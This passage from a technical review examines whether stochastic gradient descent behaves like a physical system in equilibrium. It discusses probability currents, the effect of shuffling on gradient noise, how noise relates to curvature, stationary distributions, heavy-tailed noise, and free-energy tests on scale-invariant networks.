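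Other explanations fit at least as well. In a quadratic valley with constant noise, the average path of a run that starts at $\theta_0$ is $e^{-Ht}\theta_0$, which never oscillates, however strong the current. Slow drift along a nearly flat direction, however, adds power at low frequencies and produces long correlations without any loop. The size of the full gradient fell by about a factor of three over the experiment. If part of that fall came after the first 1,000 epochs, the runs had not yet reached a stationary state. Chaudhari and Soatto also used momentum in training but not in the theory, and momentum can cause oscillations.

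### Measuring the current directly

A better test is to measure the area that the weights sweep out around the minimum. Under detailed balance, clockwise and anticlockwise areas cancel on average. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, used the fact that the mean area per unit time in the plane of weights $i$ and $j$ is the corresponding entry of

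$$\tfrac12\,(H\Sigma-\Sigma H).$$

In the two-weight example this gives $0.3\,\varepsilon$, clockwise.

The theory was tested on a seven-parameter network that fitted a bell-shaped curve to 200 noisy points, and on a linear classifier with 490 weights for MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. In simulations of 10 million to 100 million steps, the measured areas and covariances closely matched the predictions, and the currents were not zero.

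Adhikari and colleagues also checked the integral fluctuation theorem from physics. If $s$ is the entropy that a stretch of trajectory produces, the average of $e^{-s}$ must be exactly 1. Stretches with negative $s$, in which the weights mostly move against the circulation, are therefore possible but rarer. The simulated averages were within 0.02% of 1 for the curve and within 2% for the digits.

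This is much stronger evidence for currents than a frequency spectrum is. Still, both models used very small learning rates and a penalty on large weights, and the classifier's loss was exactly quadratic. The experiments confirm the theory where its assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence of how large the currents are in a large network.

In the curve-fitting network, the weights also fluctuated more in steep directions than in shallow ones, the opposite of the pattern in a Gibbs distribution. Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu had reported this in 2021. Adhikari and colleagues show that it can arise without a current, using an "earthquake model" that shifts the whole loss landscape by a random amount before each step. The resulting noise covariance is proportional to $H^2$, which has the same eigenvectors as $H$. The runs reach equilibrium on a different landscape, where the variance of the weights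 is proportional to the curvature.

### What shuffling does to the noise

Chaudhari and Soatto predicted that sampling without replacement, as shuffling does, would multiply the temperature by $1-B/N$. For the digit classifier of Adhikari and colleagues, trained on 60,000 images in batches of 100, that would be a reduction of less than 0.2%. But the measured covariances were smaller by about four orders of magnitude.

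The factor $1-B/N$ accounts for the absence of repeats within a batch, but shuffling also prevents repeats across the whole epoch. In the toy problem with examples at $-1$ and $+1$, one example per batch and $\eta=0.1$, the variance settles at 0.0526 when sampling with replacement. With shuffling, each epoch contains one push to the left and one to the right, which nearly cancel, so an epoch takes $\theta$ to $0.81\,\theta\pm0.01$. The variance at the ends of epochs is 0.00029, which is 181 times smaller than with replacement. Halfway through an epoch, after a single push, it is 0.0102. Part of the reduction therefore depends on when in the epoch one looks, and Adhikari and colleagues looked at the ends of epochs.

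For $n$ batches per epoch, their formula for the noise implies that shuffling multiplies the variance at the end of an epoch by about $(\eta\lambda n)^2/12$, as long as $\eta\lambda n$ is well below 1. Ordinary training often doesn't meet this condition. For example, with $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and 400 batches, $\eta\lambda n$ is 40. The effect of each batch's noise on the weight then fades long before the epoch ends, so shuffling makes little difference in that direction.

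Shuffling does not remove the current. Over an epoch, the covariance of the noise is approximately proportional to $HCH$, which has the same axes as $H$ only if $C$ does. Shuffling also moves the centre of the distribution away from the minimum of the loss, because it adds the penalty on $\operatorname{tr}C$ described in the previous section. Adhikari and colleagues observed this shift where their formula predicted it.

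They used these results to design a sampler for Bayesian posteriors that shuffles the data, adds Gaussian noise once per epoch and corrects for the shift. For a linear model with three parameters, they calculated that the relative entropy to the posterior falls as $\eta^6$, compared with $\eta^2$ for SGLD. But the calculation treats each epoch as continuous motion. After the correction, an epoch is close to one step of the Langevin algorithm with step size $n\eta$, whose variance is too large by a fraction of about $n\eta\lambda/2$. When this finite-step bias is included, the new sampler's relative entropy also falls only as $\eta^2$.

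SGLD has currents, which a larger batch can suppress. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) estimates entropy production directly from SGLD trajectories and finds that it becomes negligible when the batches are large enough. This happens because the added isotropic noise then outweighs the batch noise. In the two-weight example, adding noise at $T=10\,\varepsilon$ reduces entropy production from 0.6 to 0.004 per unit time. Plain SGD has no added noise, so a larger batch weakens all of its noise equally and entropy production stays at 0.6.

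### How closely does the noise follow the curvature?

The strength of currents in real networks therefore depends on how well the axes of $C$ match those of $H$. A common approximation sets $C$ proportional to $H$, which would rule out currents. Ignashin and colleagues assume this proportionality near a minimum, and describe it as an empirical observation rather than a general property.

The usual argument that $C$ equals the Hessian $H$ at a minimum comes from statistics. If a classifier's predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss equals the average of $\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top$, which is $C$ at a minimum. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) points out that this assumption fails for trained networks. Each training image has one fixed label, so the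 network would have to assign that label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinitely large weights. The units do not match either, since doubling the loss doubles $H$ but quadruples $C$.

They propose a different relation between $C$ and $H$. Swapping one example for a similar one changes the inputs to a layer, and a suitable small change in the layer's weights has the same effect on the loss. The two examples' gradients therefore differ by roughly one example's Hessian $h_i$ times that weight change. If these weight changes have no preferred direction, $C$ is proportional to the average of $h_i^2$, while $H$ is the average of $h_i$, so examples with high curvature count more heavily in $C$ than in $H$.

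Zhang and colleagues then measured $C$ and $H$ for single layers of about 2,500 weights, in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the axes of $H$, the noise variance was roughly proportional to a power of the curvature, $C_{ii}\propto\lambda_i^{\gamma}$. The exponent was between 0.96 and 1.12 for squared error and between 1.08 and 1.51 for cross-entropy. Their theory predicts an exponent between 1 and 2, so the lowest value, 0.96, is slightly below the predicted range.

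These exponents show how far the runs depart from a Gibbs distribution. In a quadratic valley, the variance of the weights along an axis is $\varepsilon C_{ii}/\lambda_i$, which is proportional to $\lambda_i^{\gamma-1}$. With $\gamma=1.4$, a direction 100 times as sharp as another has 6.3 times the variance, whereas under a Gibbs distribution it would have one hundredth of the variance. These figures apply to one layer at a time, since different layers have different exponents and the network as a whole need not follow a single power law.

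Two other papers also link noise to curvature. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between $C$ and $H$ in several layers of diffusion models, which generate images by reversing a gradual addition of noise. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in the model it studies, the noise variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants. Neither result rules out currents. The two-weight example has circulation even though its noise variance in every direction is between 0.17 and 1.08 times the curvature.

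What matters for currents is the off-diagonal part of $C$ along the axes of $H$. Zhang and colleagues examined the 100 sharpest directions of an image classifier and found an average correlation of 0.066 between the noise in different directions, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of $C$. The axes thus match well but not perfectly. For two directions with curvatures $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and noise correlation $r$, the rate of entropy production is

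$$\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}\cdot\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

With curvatures 1 and 4, a correlation of 0.066 gives 0.008 per unit time. But contributions from different pairs add up when the correlations are weak. Ten directions of curvature 1 and ten of curvature 4 would produce roughly 0.8, more than in the two-weight example, where the correlation is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues report that another measure of mismatch, the size of $CH-HC$, can be even larger for the real $C$ than for a randomly rotated one. They treat this measure with caution because it gives extra weight to pairs of directions with very different curvatures. But those pairs also contribute most to entropy production, so a low average correlation is not enough to show that a network is close to detailed balance.

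## Do the weights settle into a stationary distribution?

The currents in the previous section are those of a stationary distribution. A neural network may have no such distribution, or infinitely many. The Langevin algorithm adds noise to all the weights at every step, whatever their current values, but mini-batch noise is missing in some directions and can vanish entirely at weights that fit every example.

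### Directions without noise

In linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the limiting distribution of the weights depends on their initial distribution. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so SGD moves the weights only within the span of the inputs, which has at most 100 dimensions. In the other directions, of which there are at least 900, there is neither force nor noise, so the weights' components keep their initial values.

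In a nonlinear network, the noisy directions change as the weights move. The curvature of the loss can also pass noise from one direction to another. For example, noise of variance 1 might act only on the first of two weights. If the Hessian is twice the identity, the second weight settles exactly at the minimum, so the runs end up on a line. If the Hessian also has off-diagonal entries of 1, the second weight fluctuates too, and the stationary variances are $7\varepsilon/12$ and $\varepsilon/12$, where $\varepsilon=\eta/(2B)$ as before. By Hörmander's condition, noise in a quadratic valley reaches every direction unless an axis of the valley is a noiseless direction.

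If the noise vanishes in some directions but the valley still curves upwards, the stationary distribution exists but has no density. Barbieri and colleagues prove that the distribution of the runs converges to it in Wasserstein distance for a quadratic valley in which the noisy and quiet directions are not coupled. Relative entropy can't show this convergence. If the runs start from a smooth density, their distribution has a density at every finite time, so its relative entropy to the limit stays infinite while $W_2$ shrinks to zero.

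### Noise that vanishes at a solution

Suppose two examples have losses $\theta^2/4$ and $3\theta^2/4$. Both are lowest at $\theta=0$, and $C=\theta^2/4$, so the noise disappears there. With $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.95 or 0.85. After 100 steps, a typical run is about 44,000 times closer to zero than at the start, and the limit is the single point $\theta=0$. In the earlier toy problem, whose examples pulled towards $-1$ and $+1$, the noise never stopped because no weight minimized both losses.

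Corlouer and colleagues find the same contrast in deep linear networks. The noise along each singular value peaks before the network has fully learned that value and then falls to zero. Without noise in the labels, the stationary distribution is a point mass, as it is for gradient flow.

A large network usually has many solutions, and SGD stays at any solution it reaches. For instance, a two-weight network trained on a single example with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ can stop anywhere on the curve $ab=1$, so any probability distribution over that curve is stationary. Where a run ends depends on its starting point and the noise along the way, and entropy has no effect after it stops.

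A classifier's weights may also fail to settle, because cross-entropy may have no minimum at finite weights. For the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, gradient flow starting at $\theta=0$ reaches about 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$ and 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The weight grows more and more slowly but never settles, though weight decay would stop the growth.

### Entering and leaving a valley

Barbieri and colleagues divide training into a drift regime, in which the loss concentrates the runs around nearby minima, and a diffusion regime, in which noise lets them escape. They use the Fokker–Planck equation of the stochastic modified equation and keep the true, degenerate $C$.

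For the drift regime, take a minimum around which the loss has curvature at least $\lambda$ within a radius $R$, and noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Pick any number $a$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a small margin in the radii, the share of runs within the shrinking distance $Re^{-\lambda t/2}$ of the minimum is at least the share that started within $R$, minus $\varepsilon^{1-a}$. The guarantee lasts until

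$$t=\frac1\lambda\log\Big(1+\frac{R^2\lambda}{K\varepsilon^{a}}\Big),$$

where $K$ depends on the noise and the number of weights. With $\eta=0.1$, $B=128$ and $a=\frac12$, at most 2% of the runs go missing. A larger $a$ lets the cloud contract further but weakens the guarantee about how many runs remain in it. In this phase the starting distribution largely decides which valley a run is in.

For the diffusion regime, they bound the mean time to leave. A run that starts within a distance $r$ of the minimum needs on average at least

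$$\frac{R^2-r^2}{2\varepsilon\sigma^2 d}$$

to get further than $R$ away, where $d$ is the number of weights. This is exactly how long isotropic noise of variance $\sigma^2$ would take on flat ground, so the bound gives no credit for the pull of the valley. The factor $\sigma^2d$ is also pessimistic for low-rank noise. The proof needs only an upper bound on the trace of $C$, which can be far smaller.

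The upper bound requires a single direction in which the noise variance is at least $\beta>0$ throughout the region. If the region fits in a ball of radius $R$ and the slope of the loss never exceeds $M$, the mean time to leave is at most

$$\frac1M\left(e^{2M(R+1)^2/(\beta\varepsilon)}-1\right).$$

Other researchers had earlier shown this kind of exponential dependence only for noise in all directions and in the limit of small learning rates. Barbieri and colleagues removed both restrictions, but their lower and upper bounds are very far apart. For example, in the left valley of the loss $0.1\,(\theta^2-1)^2$, with noise of constant strength and $T=0.01$, a run takes a mean of roughly 115 units of time to first get 0.4 away from the minimum. The lower bound is 8 units and the upper bound is nearly $10^{92}$.

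At a solution that fits every example, $\beta$ is zero and the upper bound is infinite, which is correct because a run at such a solution stays there.

### When does a stationary distribution exist?

Barbieri and colleagues also prove that at least one stationary distribution exists under three conditions. Far from the origin, the loss must push the weights inwards with a force at least proportional to their distance from it. Along any straight line, the slope of the loss may fall by at most a fixed amount. The matrix $C^{1/2}$ must be bounded and change at a bounded rate.

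The proof first adds independent Gaussian noise to every step. A recent theorem of Alessio Porretta then gives a unique stationary distribution, and the distribution of the weights converges to it exponentially fast. The proof next lets the added noise go to zero. The inward force keeps probability from escaping to infinity, so some sequence of these stationary distributions converges, and its limit is stationary for the original SGD equation.

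Uniqueness and convergence are lost in this last step. The distance to equilibrium is bounded by a constant times $e^{-\omega t}$. The rate $\omega$, for which the proof gives no value, does not depend on the added noise, but the constant grows without bound as that noise disappears. For degenerate noise, Barbieri and colleagues know of no proof of convergence unless the loss is quadratic. They conjecture that $\rho$ eventually looks like a sum of local solutions, one around each minimum. How much probability each minimum receives is an open question.

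The condition on $C$ excludes even ordinary linear regression. With one weight, the gradient of an example is $x_i(x_i\theta-y_i)$, whose variance across examples grows like $\theta^2$ if the inputs differ in size. Weight decay supplies the inward force but doesn't change this growth. So the theorem proves that a stationary distribution exists only for better-behaved problems than the ones people train networks on.

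### Flat directions

Ignashin and colleagues go further and state that nearly flat directions have no stationary distribution. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, runs that start together at a critical point (where the gradient is zero) have a variance of about

$$\eta^2k\,\frac{C_{ii}}{B}$$

after $k$ steps, as long as $\eta k|\lambda|$ is much smaller than 1. This is free diffusion, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps. In sharp directions the variance levels off. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, $C/B=cH$, small steps give

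$$\frac{\eta c}{2}\left(1-e^{-2\eta\lambda k}\right),$$

so all curved directions should end with the same variance.

This suggests another explanation for the finding of Feng and Tu that weights fluctuate more in steep directions. With $\eta=0.001$ and $k=500$, the variance in a direction with curvature 50 has long since reached its final value, while the variance in a direction with curvature 0.05 has reached only 5% of the same value. The weights fluctuate less in the flat direction because they have not had time to spread. Adhikari and colleagues' "earthquake" explanation, by contrast, applies to runs that have already settled.

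Ignashin and colleagues tested the growth in spread on two models small enough for an exact Hessian. The first was a digit classifier with 386 weights, which they ran 1,000 times from the same trained point. The second was a small language model that learned to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest curvature was about 6 in the classifier and 217 in the language model, and most curvatures in both were close to zero. Runs kept spreading in the flat directions and stayed confined in the sharp ones. The theory predicts the shape of this pattern but not its scale. Their test on a model with 6.6 million weights covered only the sharpest directions, so the growth in flat directions is untested at that size.

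Steady growth over a limited number of steps also cannot show that a direction will never settle. At $\eta=0.001$, the gap to the final variance takes 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$ in a direction with curvature 0.01. Some of the measured curvatures were slightly negative, so a few directions may have spread because the starting point was not quite a minimum. If $C$ were exactly proportional to $H$, a perfectly flat direction would receive no noise. Ignashin and colleagues' formula adds a small constant to the curvature in the noise term, and that constant produces the spreading in flat directions.

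*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports a theorem that, for sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations, the set of weights with loss below any given level is connected and extends to infinity. Without weight decay, the weights can therefore wander indefinitely while the loss stays low. With weight decay, their variance along a flat direction with constant noise has a stationary value, but runs approach it very slowly at the usual small values of weight decay.

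### Movement after the loss has levelled off

The weights of large networks do keep moving. For *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Daniel Kunin and colleagues took five standard image classifiers whose performance had already converged and resumed training them for ten more epochs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The length of each step stayed roughly constant, while the squared distance from the starting point grew like $k^c$, where $k$ is the number of steps. Brownian motion has $c=1$, and physicists call diffusion with any other exponent anomalous.

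Kunin and colleagues explain this with a stationary distribution, even though it looks like evidence against one. In their model the loss is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian with $C$ proportional to $H$, and SGD has momentum, so each step carries over a fraction of the previous one. The runs have already settled into a stationary state, but each one still drifts away from where it was when the measurement began.

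Even without momentum, such a model can produce a power law. A stationary run in a valley with curvatures $\lambda_i$ and variances $V_i$ has moved, after a time $t$, a mean squared distance of

$$\sum_i2V_i\left(1-e^{-\lambda_it}\right).$$

Suppose the variances are equal and the number of directions with curvature above $\lambda$ grows like $\lambda^{-s}$ as $\lambda$ falls, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The sum then grows like $t^s$ until the flattest directions have relaxed. A power law over a limited time is therefore compatible with ordinary noise and a stationary state.

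Momentum also affects how fast the distance grows. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and $\eta=0.0001$, the weights oscillate in directions with curvature above about 26. In flatter directions the velocity keeps its sign for longer, so the distance grows faster. Raising the learning rate makes the weights oscillate in more directions, and in experiments with ResNet-18, one of the networks, it did lower the exponent. Changing the batch size also altered the exponent, although batch size does not affect whether the weights oscillate in a given direction.

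After one measurement to fix an unknown constant, the model predicted the mean squared step length across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, but Kunin and colleagues could derive only trends for the exponent, not its value. The stationary state remains an assumption, because a network whose weights spread forever along the flattest directions could show the same growth over ten epochs.

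### A diffusion equation with memory

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, take slow spreading as a sign that the diffusion equation itself needs changing. They compare the flat regions of the loss to a porous rock, in which a particle wanders into dead ends. Their equation replaces the time derivative of $\rho$ by a fractional derivative of order $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1{\Gamma(1-r)}\int_0^t\frac{1}{(t-s)^r}\,\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial s}\;ds,$$

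where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is a weighted average over all past rates of change, so the present density no longer determines what happens next. If the runs start in a distribution that is stationary for the ordinary equation, every past rate of change is zero, so they stay in it under the fractional equation too. From any other start, the memory slows the approach to equilibrium without altering the equilibrium, which within a region of constant diffusion is again a Gibbs distribution.

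SGD with independent batches and no momentum has no such memory, because $\rho_k$ alone determines $\rho_{k+1}$. A fractional equation can at best summarise the motion averaged over many directions with different relaxation times.

In the experiments, the weights' distance from their starting point closely followed a power law in the number of steps. The exponent was between 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models and at most 0.004 in three image classifiers, compared with 0.5 for Brownian motion. With an exponent of 0.004, taking ten times as many steps increases the distance by less than 1%, so the classifiers' weights had practically stopped moving farther from their starting point.

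These fits do not test the porous picture. In the theory, the exponent equals $d_s/(2q)$, where $q$ is the local learning coefficient and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, measures how fast runs fill the accessible volume. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ from the fitted exponent and the estimate of $q$, so the formula holds automatically. Their prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds $q$ then means only that the exponent is at most one half.

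A separate test compared where many small networks ended up after SGD training with an approximate Bayesian posterior. After a correction for how accessible each region is, the two nearly agreed, with a relative entropy of 0.009. However, the length scale in that correction was chosen by its fit to the SGD runs. The paper also assumes that an approximate steady state exists, and acknowledges that noisy labels could prevent one.

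### Escape when the noise grows with the loss

Vanishing noise also changes how runs move between valleys. Under the Arrhenius law, the waiting time before a run leaves a valley depends on the difference in loss between the barrier and the valley floor. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues show in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) that for squared error, it depends instead on the difference in the logarithm of the loss.

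The case of one weight shows why. With squared error, an example's gradient is its error times the slope of the network's output. The variance of the gradients is then roughly $2hL$, where $h$ is a typical curvature, and the stochastic modified equation becomes

$$d\theta=-L'\,dt+\sqrt{2\eta hL/B}\;dW .$$

Now give each run a clock that ticks in proportion to its current loss, $ds=L\,dt$. On this clock,

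$$d\theta=-(\log L)'\,ds+\sqrt{2\eta h/B}\;dW_s .$$

This is a Langevin equation with constant temperature $\eta h/B$ and with $\log L$ in place of $L$. If all runs were compared at the same rescaled time, their density would follow the Jordan-Kinderlehrer-Otto flow for $\log L$. At equal training times it does not, because the same training time corresponds to a different rescaled time in each run.

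The main factor in the waiting time is now

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{barrier}}}{L_{\text{valley}}}\right)^{B/(\eta h)}.$$

Let $\eta h/B=0.1$ and consider two barriers of height 0.1. The factor is 2.6 if the loss rises from 1 to 1.1, but 26 billion if it rises from 0.01 to 0.11. At fixed temperature, both barriers would have the same Arrhenius factor. The waiting time goes to infinity as the loss in the valley goes to zero, which agrees with the point masses above.

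With many weights, Mori and colleagues' formula depends strongly on how many unusually large curvatures the valley has and how large they typically are. They use this to explain why SGD tends to end up in flat minima with few sharp directions. The mechanism depends on the noise shrinking with the loss, so label noise or a loss that stays well above zero weakens it.

### The dispute over heavy tails

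Everything so far has assumed noise with finite variance. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued instead that batch gradients in deep networks have tails too heavy for the central limit theorem. They modelled the noise with stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds independent copies. These distributions have a tail index $p$ of at most 2, with $p=2$ giving the Gaussian. For smaller $p$, the chance of a value beyond $x$ falls only like $x^{-p}$, and the variance is infinite. With $p=1.5$, a batch of 64 would reduce the noise by a factor of 4, instead of 8 as with finite variance.

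Lévy motion then replaces Brownian motion, and a run can leave a valley in a single jump instead of climbing out. For small noise, the time it takes to leave grows like the $p$-th power of the valley's width and hardly depends on the barrier's height. SGD would therefore favour wide valleys for a reason unrelated to free energy.

Zeke Xie, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama objected in 2021 that the evidence for heavy-tailed noise came from pooling the noise of all the weights as if it had one distribution. Pooling alone can create heavy tails. Suppose 99% of the weights have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and 1% have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. The pooled values have a kurtosis (a standard measure of tail weight) of about 294, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, though no single weight's noise has heavy tails. The objection is a strong one because the strength of mini-batch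 noise varies enormously between directions. Kunin and colleagues knew of the heavy-tail argument and kept the Gaussian assumption.

At fixed weights, a finite data set has a largest gradient, so the variance is finite and power-law tails can hold only up to that size. It is still an open question whether the sum of many steps becomes Gaussian before the weights have moved far.

Even Gaussian gradients can produce heavy tails in the weights. In the toy model of Ignashin and colleagues, the slopes and curvatures are all Gaussian, yet the variance of the weight grows forever. By a theorem of Harry Kesten, the distribution of the weight still converges to a stationary distribution. With the numbers used earlier, the chance of finding a run beyond $x$ in the limit falls roughly like $x^{-1.9}$, so the stationary distribution has infinite variance and lies at an infinite Wasserstein distance from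 every distribution with finite variance.

Lévy noise would make the Wasserstein description fail sooner. If the runs start with finite variance, their variance is infinite at any later time, and so is the $W_2$ distance from their initial distribution. In a quadratic valley the mean loss is infinite too, so free energy cannot measure progress. A fractional Laplacian replaces $T\Delta\rho$ in the equation for $\rho$ and moves probability over long distances at once. *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation* (2024) studies this equation, which is fractional in space, whereas the equation with memory is fractional in time.

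Matthias Erbar showed in 2014 that when the loss is constant, such jump diffusion still increases entropy as steeply as possible, in a distance built from jumps instead of continuous displacements. This partly answers the question Adams and colleagues asked about heavy-tailed particles. When the loss varies, the Gibbs distribution is generally no longer stationary under Lévy noise, so the distribution of the weights no longer follows the steepest descent of the free energy in the 1998 theorem.

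## Does the free-energy picture fit networks as they are trained in practice?

A direct test would measure the mean loss and entropy of trained networks and check whether they minimise a free energy. Ildus Sadrtdinov led two such studies of image classifiers in 2025. Both use networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. Multiplying the weights in front of such a layer by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Its length $r$ still affects training. If $r$ doubles, the gradient halves, and a displacement of a given size turns the vector half as far. The effective step size is therefore $\eta/r^2$.

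### A temperature inferred from loss and entropy

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov and three co-authors fixed $r$ at 1 by rescaling the weights after every step. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at each of 28 step sizes, with independent batches of 128 images. A narrow network with 8 channels could not fit all the training images, but a wide one with 64 channels could.

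In the narrow network, loss and entropy levelled off at values that increased with the step size. From these values the researchers inferred a temperature,

$$T(\eta)=\frac{dU}{dS},$$

where $U$ is the mean loss and $S$ the estimated entropy. It rose smoothly with $\eta$. The wide network behaved in the same way for step sizes between 0.001 and about 0.005. At small step sizes its loss and entropy never levelled off, and the ratio of their changes over time fell steadily towards zero. A ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-100 data gave the same pattern.

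Much of this agreement follows from how $T$ is defined. Setting $T=dU/dS$ makes the slope of $U-TS$ zero at the observed step size, and the paper acknowledges that the minimum holds by construction. The remaining test is whether $T$ is well defined and rises with $\eta$, which requires a plot of loss against entropy to curve upwards.

Many distributions other than the Gibbs distribution pass this test. One is the stationary distribution in the earlier two-weight valley, where noise correlated between the weights keeps probability circulating. Its mean loss is $\varepsilon=\eta/(2B)$ above the minimum and its entropy is $\log\varepsilon$ plus a constant, so the inferred temperature is $\varepsilon$, which rises with $\eta$ as required. But the circulation never stops producing entropy. The test cannot detect this because it compares each distribution only with those from other step sizes,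 whereas the Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of all distributions.

The entropy estimate is also crude. It uses $N=1{,}000$ weight vectors from a single run and connects each one to its 50 nearest neighbours. If $\ell$ is the total length of the connections and $d$ the number of weights, the estimate is

$$S=d\log\ell-(d-1)\log N.$$

With $N$ fixed, the estimate is $d$ times the logarithm of a typical distance, plus a constant. For a network with 24,408 weights, a 1% increase in all distances raises the estimate by 243. A thousand points also span at most 999 dimensions, so they contain little information about the shape of the distribution. The estimate would increase with the step size $\eta$ even for a run that diffused freely and never settled, because the distances would grow in proportion to $\eta$. Computing $dS$ removes only the part of the bias that does not depend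 on $\eta$.

The fall to zero in the wide network can be explained by a cloud of runs shrinking towards a solution at the same rate in every direction. The cloud's mean loss $U$ is then proportional to the square of its width $s$, and its entropy $S$ is $d\log s$ plus a constant, so the ratio $dU/dS$ equals $2U/d$ and goes to zero with the loss. It is less certain that the noise vanishes in this network. If every example's gradient vanished at the solution, the typical gradient of single examples would shrink in proportion to the full gradient, but in the experiment it shrank only as the full gradient to the power 0.78. The power was closer to 1 on smaller training sets, and the researchers judged that settling the question for the full set would take impractically long.

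### Weight decay as pressure

Ordinary training lets $r$ vary and controls it with weight decay, the penalty $\frac\gamma2\|\theta\|^2$. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics ...* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) treats $\gamma$ as a pressure and $r^2/2$ as a volume.

The length of the weight vector settles where two effects balance. The gradient of the loss is perpendicular to $\theta$, so by Pythagoras' theorem each gradient step makes the vector longer. It adds $\eta^2s^2/r^2$ to $r^2$, where $s^2$ is the mean squared batch gradient at $r=1$. Weight decay removes about $2\eta\gamma r^2$. The two are equal when

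$$r^4=\frac{\eta s^2}{2\gamma}.$$

If noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction dominates the gradient, then $s^2=\sigma^2(d-1)/B$. The direction of the weights then follows a Gibbs distribution on the unit sphere, with temperature

$$T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2Br^2}=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma\sigma^2}{2B(d-1)}} .$$

Combining the two formulas gives $\gamma\cdot\frac{r^2}2=\frac{d-1}2\,T$, which has the form of the ideal gas law, where pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature. The stationary distribution minimises $U-TS+\gamma r^2/2$, the quantity that a gas minimises at fixed temperature and pressure.

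Sadrtdinov and colleagues confirmed this minimum in a simulation with three weights and isotropic noise, again comparing only the distributions from different settings. For real networks they replace the loss by the implicit potential of Chaudhari and Soatto. Since nobody can calculate that potential for these networks, they could not test the minimum there. They tested the formula for $r$ and a relation between entropy and the two training settings:

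$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\gamma}=\frac{d-1}2 .$$

Such equations are called Maxwell relations in thermodynamics. To check this one, they fitted a quadratic surface to the measured entropies and computed its slopes.

| Network and data | Largest error in the relation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5.6% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 17.6% |
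| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% |

The two largest errors occur near the edges of the tested range, and the average errors for those networks are 6.1% and 12.3%. The measured $r$ also agreed with the formula, except at large $\eta$ and $\gamma$, where the full gradient adds noticeably to $s^2$. The ideal gas law requires a constant $\sigma^2$, but $\sigma^2$ varied, mainly with the product $\eta\gamma$, so the researchers had to measure it at each setting.

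Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves that the entropy relation follows from a symmetry, so it is not good evidence for equilibrium. If the initial weights are multiplied by $a$, $\eta$ is multiplied by $a^2$ and $\gamma$ is divided by $a^2$, then with the same batches every later weight vector is exactly $a$ times what it was before. The stationary distribution keeps its shape but lies on a sphere $a$ times as large, so its entropy rises by $(d-1)\log a$. Since $\log\eta$ rises by $2\log a$ and $\log\gamma$ falls by the same amount, the relation follows. The argument works for any noise and any step size, whether or not the stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution.

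The same symmetry applies to the entropy estimate. In the 2025 study, the estimate is the sum of a term computed from the directions of the weight vectors and $(d-1)$ times the logarithm of their average length. Rescaling doesn't change the directions, so even a badly biased estimate would satisfy the relation once the runs had settled. The 3% match therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

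Itin also looked for irreversibility in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test averages the change in curvature from one weight vector to the next, weighted by the displacement between them. This weighted change flips sign when the two vectors are swapped, so its average is zero if forward and reversed pairs are equally likely. Itin found an asymmetry over finite stretches of training. This does not by itself prove that there are circulating currents, because finite steps can break time symmetry even when the corresponding diffusion is reversible, and some runs may still have been drifting.

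### Functions can settle before weights do

The balance between gradient steps and weight decay also determines how long the length $r$ takes to settle. If $s^2$ is constant, the equation for $r^4$ is linear, and the distance of $r^4$ from its balanced value shrinks as $e^{-4\eta\gamma k}$ after $k$ steps. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.0005$, the distance shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 5,000 steps, or about 13 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

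Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, named the product $\eta\gamma$ the intrinsic learning rate. Once $r$ has settled, the effective step size $\eta/r^2$ equals $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma}/s$, so it depends on $\eta$ and $\gamma$ only through their product. This explains why the error creeps back up after the learning rate is cut. A tenfold cut at first reduces the effective step size tenfold. The weights then slowly shrink, which raises the effective step size until it is only about 3.2 times smaller than before the cut, and the noise grows again along with it.

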